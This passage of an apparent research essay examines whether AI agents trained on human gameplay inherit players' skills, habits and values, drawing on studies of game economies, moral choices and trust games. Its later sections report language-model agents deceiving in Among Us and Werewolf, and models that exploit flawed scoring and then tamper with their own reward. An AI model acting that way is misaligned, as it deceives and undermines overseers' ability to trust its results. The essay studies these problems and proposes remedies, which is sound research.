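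Some evidence suggests that people who play action games differ from those who don't, even in basic skills. Benoit Bediou and colleagues combined many earlier studies in *Meta-analysis of Action Video Game Impact on Perceptual, Attentional, and Cognitive Skills* (2018). Regular players of action games scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of perception, attention and thinking. Part of this gap may exist because people with quick reactions enjoy such games. But in training experiments, people who trained on action games also improved about a third of a standard deviation more than those who trained on other games. An agent that copies experienced players may therefore react faster than most people, which could be useful in a robot but misleading in a simulation of ordinary drivers.

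Route planning also appears to vary with where people grew up, though simpler skills such as steering around obstacles may not. In *Entropy of City Street Networks Linked to Future Spatial Navigation Ability* (2022), Antoine Coutrot and colleagues studied 397,162 people in 38 countries who had played Sea Hero Quest, a phone game about steering a boat to a series of targets. They used the first levels, which need no navigation, to adjust for skill with the game. People who had grown up outside cities navigated better on average, while people from cities with grid-like streets did better on levels with regular layouts.

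Cooperation varies much more. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities play the same game for money. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and could put any number into a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so it cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but gained the group 0.6. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed generously, which discouraged cooperation.

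All the participants were students playing under the same rules, so differences in age, education or the game can explain little of this range. The result may not apply to online games, because this was a laboratory game about money and online players may share habits across borders that students in different cities don't. Still, an agent that learned teamwork from players in one city could learn norms that players in another would find strange or hostile.

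Attitudes to risk differ too, but a player's country is only a weak guide to them. Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). They found that willingness to take risks varied more within countries than between them, and that women were less willing than men in most countries. A sample of a few players from each of many countries would therefore miss much of the variety if all of them were young men who liked shooters.

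In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' speech recognisers and found that, on average, they got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 per cent for white ones. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too little speech by Black Americans. An agent that learns to talk from PLAICraft's microphone recordings could have similar trouble with accents that few of the 232 players share, and it would learn almost nothing about how people cooperate in other languages.

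There is much less direct evidence about game-trained agents. The best evidence is from Maia and covers only skill: its models did best on players rated close to the band they were trained on. None of the projects in the table reports a similar comparison by age, sex or country. The differences between people described above make it plausible that agents trained on different groups would also differ, but they don't show by how much, or whether training on many games would reduce those differences.

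A researcher could test this the way McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested ratings. The researcher would train one agent on each group's play, keeping the game, the hours and the players' skill the same, and measure how well each agent predicted new players from both groups. Few datasets would allow this. Even if PLAICraft's researchers shared what each player told them, dividing the 232 people by two sexes, four age groups and three levels of experience would leave an average of fewer than ten people per group.

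## Whether behaviour in play shows the values wanted in agents

Even if a dataset matched the population in age, sex and country, it could be a poor guide to how agents should behave, because everyone in it was playing a game. Most people who lie in Diplomacy or shoot strangers in Counter-Strike don't behave that way at work. Social scientists debated what such behaviour reveals long before developers trained agents on it.

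### The mapping principle and its critics

In *The Mapping Principle, and a Research Framework for Virtual Worlds* (2010), the communication researcher Dmitri Williams gave the name "mapping" to the extent to which people behave in a virtual space as they do in a physical one. He wanted researchers to test it case by case, and expected it to depend on whether players feel risks and losses as strongly as they would offline.

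Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, interpret the principle more boldly, taking it to mean that players' behaviour is not very far from people's behaviour in the real world. The economist Edward Castronova goes further on economic behaviour. In *Online Behavior is Real*, he sums up two studies as showing that economic behaviour in virtual environments matches real behaviour, both for individuals and for whole economies.

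Sceptics reply that games suspend ordinary norms. The rules may reward killing, a defeated player loses little, and someone playing a pirate may do what a pirate would do. Shafer discusses moral management theory, which holds that players set their moral objections aside so they can keep enjoying a violent game. Shafer points out that the theory doesn't cover games that let players choose between a good act and an evil one.

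Some positions fall in between. *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories* (Ducheneaut, 2010) argues that researchers sometimes can't assume a direct mapping between behaviour inside and outside a game, but that this is less common than one might think, and that they can explain the failures and allow for them. Lehdonvirta objects to the term "virtual world" because it invites researchers to treat a game as a separate society, like a city or a country. On that view, cheating a friend in a game is a real act against that friend.

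### Prices in fantasy economies

The economic evidence for mapping is fairly good. Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, built two copies of a fantasy world based on Shakespeare's *Richard III* and let 43 students play for a month. The copies differed only in the price of a weak healing potion, which cost 15 gold pieces in one and 30 in the other. Students bought an average of 27.1 potions at the low price and 15.4 at the high one, or 43 per cent fewer. Economists find responses of that size for many ordinary goods.

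The software recorded how many potions the merchants sold but not who bought them, so the researchers couldn't run a full test of statistical significance. A few students who hoarded potions could have shifted the averages. All the students came from two classes about video games, and most were men.

A much larger study used 314 million transactions from EverQuest II. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, the game's economy behaved much as economists would expect, but with larger swings. On one server, prices rose by more than 50 per cent in five months after the population changed and new money entered the game.

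These studies show that players use scarce resources sensibly, but they reveal little about players' morals, because a generous player and a ruthless one would both buy fewer potions when the price doubled. Castronova and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found normal economic behaviour even in pigeons.

### The last days of a test world

ArcheAge, a Korean online role-playing game, provided a better test of what players do when their actions stop mattering. Its developer ran a trial version for 11 weeks in 2011 and 2012 and then deleted every character. Kang and colleagues analysed 275 million records of what 81,174 players did during the trial.

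The game classes killing a player of one's own race as murder and penalises it. The ratio of murders to permitted fights between players started high, fell, and rose again in the last third of the trial. But only 334 players, 0.4 per cent of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the final two weeks, though the share among those still playing must have been higher. Chat in the social channels did not become more negative, and people who stayed to the end sent more messages and formed more groups on their last day.

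Players did give up on self-improvement. They completed fewer quests and gained fewer levels, presumably because they would never enjoy the results. An agent trained to imitate play from these last days would learn to treat quests as not worth finishing.

Kang and colleagues also compared people who stayed until the end with people who had quit earlier. Neither group had reason to fear penalties on their last day. The researchers ranked actions by how consistently unusual last-day changes were increases rather than decreases. Killing other players ranked sixth for those who quit early and 48th for those who stayed. The researchers suspect that the early leavers had lost their attachment to the game. The ranking doesn't show how many players in either group killed others, but it is evidence against the idea that players drop their norms whenever penalties disappear.

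### An accidental plague

In September 2005, an update to World of Warcraft added a monster that infected players with a disease called Corrupted Blood. The developers meant the disease to stay in one area, but players carried it into crowded cities, mostly through their pets. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and soldiers then passed it on without dying.

Players reacted in very different ways. *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) reports that players with healing powers rushed to the outbreaks to help, and may have prolonged the epidemic by keeping infected people alive. Kang and colleagues mention others who quarantined themselves, sold fake cures or deliberately used their pets to infect a crowd. The game's developer, Blizzard, tried to isolate infected players and failed, so it reset the servers.

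Lofgren and Fefferman argued that people invest so much in their characters that planned outbreaks in a game could show roughly how they would react to a real one. They accepted that players take more risks because their characters can come back to life, but thought researchers might be able to estimate the difference. Fifteen years later, McVernon and Vally concluded in *Did an accidental 'blood plague' in World of Warcraft help scientists* (2022) that disease modellers had made no meaningful use of such data, even during the Covid pandemic. They think online behaviour may be too far from reality to be of practical use.

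During the outbreak, some players helped others, some cheated and some hid, as people do in real epidemics. But nobody recorded it to research standards, so the number of players who did each is unknown. An agent trained to imitate players from such accounts could reproduce these behaviours in the wrong proportions.

### Moral choices in stories

Many role-playing games let players decide whether to rob, help or betray the characters they meet. Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral concerns and then recorded them playing the first act of Fallout 3. Most players treated the computer-controlled characters as if they were real people, and their questionnaire answers predicted some of the differences in their choices. Players who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but enjoyed the game no less.

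Andrew Weaver told Popular Science's *Want to Dominate The Game?* (2012) that the people who made immoral choices were mostly experienced players, who did whatever made their character stronger. Presumably they had already played such games once according to their conscience. Developers who recruit experienced players for training data, as the GameHorizon researchers did, may therefore record more of this strategic play than they would from beginners.

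Players' moral choices also depend on the game. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2023) collects figures from game developers showing that about 10 per cent of players took the evil path in Fable, while a third chose the harsher of the two main styles in Mass Effect 3. The two options aren't equally wicked, so the figures don't show that one audience is worse than the other. Weaver also excludes games such as Grand Theft Auto from the argument, because attacking pedestrians there has no lasting effect on the story, and players do it more from curiosity than malice.

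Weaver and Lewis learned about guilt by asking players how they felt. A gameplay record of a theft would look the same whether or not the player felt guilty about it.

### Trust among avatars

Economists have also tested how people in virtual worlds treat each other when real money is involved. In the trust game, two strangers each start with the same amount, E. The first sends some of it, x, to the second. The experimenter triples it, and the second player sends back any amount, y. They end up with

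first player: E − x + y

second player: E + 3x − y

A selfish second player returns nothing, so x measures trust and y measures trustworthiness.

Füllbrunn, Richwien and Sadrieh (2009), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Anonymous Virtual Worlds*, ran a trust game with people they approached on a German university campus and in Second Life, an online world where people socialise and trade. First players sent 56 per cent of their money on campus but only 31 per cent in Second Life. But those who sent money in Second Life got back an average of 114 per cent more than they had sent, compared with 16 per cent more on campus. The stakes were lower in Second Life, at about $3.70 compared with $5.40 on campus.

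Fiedler and Haruvy (2009), in *The lab versus the virtual lab and virtual field*, separated the effect of the setting from that of the people. Some of their students played without talking to anyone, while others first chatted for 15 minutes through avatars in Second Life. A third group consisted of regular Second Life users, who also chatted first:

| Players | Share sent | Share of the second player's money returned |
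|---|---|---|
| Students, no chat | 50.5% | 34.7% |
| Students, after avatar chat | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| Second Life users, after avatar chat | 59.5% | 29.1% |

Students who had chatted through avatars sent 24 percentage points more than students who hadn't. Second Life users sent 15 points less than students in the same setting, so that gap reflects differences between the participants. The Second Life users were nine years older on average and came from many countries, while the students were all in Germany.

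Studies disagree about whether people in Second Life are more trustworthy than people outside it. Füllbrunn and colleagues found that Second Life users returned more than people on campus, whereas Fiedler and Haruvy found that they returned less than students. Atlas and Putterman (2010), in *Trust among the Avatars*, found high levels of both trust and reciprocity in a virtual world. Small changes in recruitment or conversation seem to matter as much as whether the meeting is virtual, so developers can't use one fixed correction to predict behaviour outside play from behaviour in it.

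### One attack, two motives

Suppose a player attacks a stranger in a game where dying means a ten-second wait. The attacker may like hurting people, or may dislike it but want the points and think the wait hardly matters. Both motives fit the recording, but they would lead to opposite behaviour where people can really get hurt.

A small model with invented numbers shows why more recordings don't help. Let h be the number of seconds the victim loses, w the value the attacker places on each of those seconds, and g everything else the attacker gains, such as points. The attack is worth

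V = g + wh

and the player attacks with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−V)), the same logistic curve that reward models use. One player likes harm and cares about nothing else, so g = 0 and w = 0.1. The other dislikes harm but wants the points, so g = 2 and w = −0.1. At ten seconds V is 1 for both of them, but the probabilities separate as the harm grows:

| Victim loses | Player who likes harm | Player who wants the points |
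|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 73% | 73% |
| 20 seconds | 88% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 99.8% | 1.8% |

A million recordings at ten seconds would establish only that g + 10w = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the general problem that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, including the goal of valuing every outcome equally.

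Researchers can separate players' motives by using records in which what players stand to gain or lose varies. They could compare ordinary matches with a mode in which death is permanent, or look at attacks that earn no points. But inferring how people treat the risk of a broken leg from how they treat the loss of sixty seconds in a game is still a guess, because the data don't show that people weigh the two on the same scale.

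In the ArcheAge trial, the consequences of murder varied in a way that helps separate possible motives. Players who quit early escaped the penalty, but their victims played on with the loss. On the final day the victims lost nothing lasting either, since the developer was about to delete their characters. If players killed only because it did no real harm, killing should have stood out most among those who stayed to the end. It stood out among the early leavers instead, which fits spite or indifference better. But the leavers had also grown tired of the game, so the comparison can't establish any one player's motive.

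A behaviour clone learns to attack 73 per cent of the time when the screen looks a certain way, without inferring a motive. The recordings don't determine what it will do in a real street. A developer who fits a reward function to the same recordings has to choose, knowingly or not, between explanations of why the players attacked.

### Skills, habits and values

Distinguishing skills, habits and values makes the question easier. A skill is the ability to achieve a result, such as hitting a target or finding a route. A habit is something a person tends to do without thinking it over. A value is something a person gives weight to when outcomes conflict, even if acting on it leaves them worse off.

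Gameplay records are most useful for teaching skills. A player who protects friends and one who hunts strangers may aim the same way, so their motives hardly matter to an agent learning to aim. The *D2E* tests suggested that some of what agents learn from play may also help robots.

Large, unfiltered records of play capture players' habits, some of which carry over from ordinary life. Jarrett (2006), in *Get out of my cyberspace!*, describes a study of 835 two-person interactions in Second Life, in which avatars kept their distance and avoided eye contact much as people do in person. Other habits come from the game or the character. Castronova and colleagues cite experiments in which people with taller avatars behaved more confidently. An agent trained on such play would learn behaviour that depended partly on the player's avatar.

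Values are the hardest to learn from play, and how much a developer can learn depends on the type of data:

| Data | Skills | Habits | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match archives | Many, especially from strong players | How people play that game | Mainly what the game rewards |
| Play to instructions | The requested tasks | Some, shaped by the request | Little beyond doing as asked |
| Messages with lies labelled | Bargaining | How people talk and mislead | When players lie, if the rules allow it |
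| Judgements of play | What counts as success | What looks human | What judges want in the game |
| Judgements of the real use | What counts as success there | What people find normal there | What judges want there |

Even a perfect mapping would show only how people behave, not how they want an agent to behave. People sometimes break promises when it suits them, but few would buy an assistant that did the same. CICERO's developers faced this problem when they tried to have it learn from players' messages without copying the lies.

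### Do agents carry game norms elsewhere?

A direct test would be to train two agents on the same game, one on friendly play and one on hostile play, then give both the same work outside games and compare how they treat people. No published test of this kind is known for agents trained on human play.

Several studies from 2026 measure deception in games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines language-model agents in Among Us, where hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses what language models write when they play Werewolf, a similar game. The rules of Among Us allow impostors to lie. These studies can show how models deceive when the game calls for it, but not whether practising deception makes them less honest elsewhere.

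The closest evidence that values in training data carry over to a model's behaviour comes from language models trained on text. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to express particular values and then tested with 500 harmful instructions. Models trained towards violence or deception refused less often than the original model, while those trained towards empathy, honesty or legality refused more often. Training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for violence or deception did. A developer could therefore remove everything that looked harmful from a dataset and still make a model less safe by training on it.

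Bad habits can also spread from one training task to another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models learned to exploit easy flaws in how their work was scored, then went on to more serious exploits, such as tampering with their own reward. Standard safety training didn't prevent this. Many game players also look for loopholes. Speedrunners, whose videos NitroGen's developers used, often exploit bugs to finish games. It's an open question whether an agent that copies such players becomes more inclined to cheat at other tasks.

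An agent could also pick up game norms from a simulated world. *Programmable World Model* (2026) presents a model trained on footage from Cyberpunk 2077, Forza Horizon 6 and Grand Theft Auto V. Its developers tested it on 50 combat clips to see whether the generated video matched the state of the game, including which characters had died. An agent practising in such a world could learn that gunfire and collisions have as few consequences as they do in the game, even if nobody showed it a player attacking someone.

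### Filtering and instructions

The simplest remedy is to remove unwanted behaviour from the data. SIMA's developers did this by avoiding games with extreme violence. Filtering individual acts keeps more of the data than excluding whole games, but it misses some of the unwanted behaviour. If a million encounters between players include 50,000 attacks, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the attacks but also discards 5 per cent of the peaceful encounters would leave 5,000 attacks among 907,500 encounters. An agent cloned from the filtered data would then attack about once in 180 encounters instead of once in 20.

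Filtering attacks out of the data also can't teach an agent why attacking is wrong. It only keeps the agent from practising attacks. A filter that removes every scene with a weapon discards the scenes in which players could have shot someone and chose not to, which are the best evidence of restraint in the data.

A developer could instead keep the attacks and attach the rules of the game to each recording, such as a note that players who die lose ten seconds and that attacks are allowed. The agent then learns what people do under those rules. AlphaStar's training similarly gave the agent a summary of each player's strategy. But real work has different rules, and the agent has no examples of players acting under them.

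A related method, inoculation prompting, has worked on language models. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to show it without that instruction. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* lists the method among several successful remedies, along with more varied safety training, but notes that the evidence came from closed models with few published details. For an agent trained on play, the method would depend on the agent knowing whether it is in a game. Realistic games make that harder, and a user could tell the agent that a real task is a game.

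### Feedback and the people who give it

Feedback deals with the motive problem more directly, because developers can ask about the situation they care about. Someone who watches two recordings of a warehouse robot can reject the one in which it shoves a worker aside, regardless of how players behave in shooting games. Judges can also say whether they disliked a run because the robot pushed someone or because it was slow, so the developer learns which fault to correct.

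*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines both kinds of answer. Its agents practised inside a learned simulator, so they entered no unsafe states in the actual environment during training. A standard reinforcement learning agent that practised in the environment itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe. It still drove on the grass somewhat after training, because it was rewarded for a high score, not for staying off the grass. However, a simulator built from games may be inaccurate about the harms that matter.

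Judges can also give feedback only on the situations they see. A small set of comparisons taught the Bleeding Edge agent to prefer one jumppad, but a rule such as "don't put people at risk" has to hold in situations that nobody thought to record. Judges may also miss harm that happens off screen or much later.

The main objection to feedback is that judges bring biases of their own. How much this matters depends on whether the bias changes the majority. Suppose a delivery robot can either wait for a pedestrian or squeeze past. In group A, 60 per cent of people prefer that it squeezes past, compared with 20 per cent in group B. If group A makes up 80 per cent of the judges, the share in favour is

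0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

If the public is split equally between the groups, the share is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

An agent that maximises the learned reward would always squeeze past, although most of the public would rather it waited. If instead 90 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B wanted it to squeeze past, the mix of judges wouldn't affect the outcome.

Replacing feedback with more gameplay wouldn't avoid the objection, because players are also a selected group and their recorded choices also reflect the rules of the game. With feedback, developers can at least choose the judges and record who they are. They can also ask several people about the same scene, which didn't happen in most of DeepMind's Playhouse sessions.
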